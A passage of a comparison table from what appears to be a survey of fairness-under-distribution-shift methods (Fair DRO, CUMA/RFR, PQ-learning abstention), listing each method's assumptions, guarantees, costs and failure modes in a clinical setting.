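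| Fair DRO | The shift stays within the set, often with fixed shares of groups and labels | A limit on unfairness across the set, if the method imposes one as a constraint | Accuracy, by up to 5% to 10% in tests by Mandal and colleagues; it may also level down | Gaps can reopen, for example in referral rates when a disease becomes more common in one group |
| Assumption-free training (CUMA, RFR) | Sensitivity measured on source data predicts the effect of the real shift | Nothing for any stated set of deployment distributions | Accuracy, by about 0.3 to 3 points for RFR in most tests | Gaps can widen with no warning in the source data |
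| Abstention (PQ learning) | The labelling rule stays the same, and unlabelled deployment records are usually available | Few errors in deployment and few rejections on the source | Answers for some patients, possibly most of a small group | The model accepts familiar-looking patients and mislabels them |
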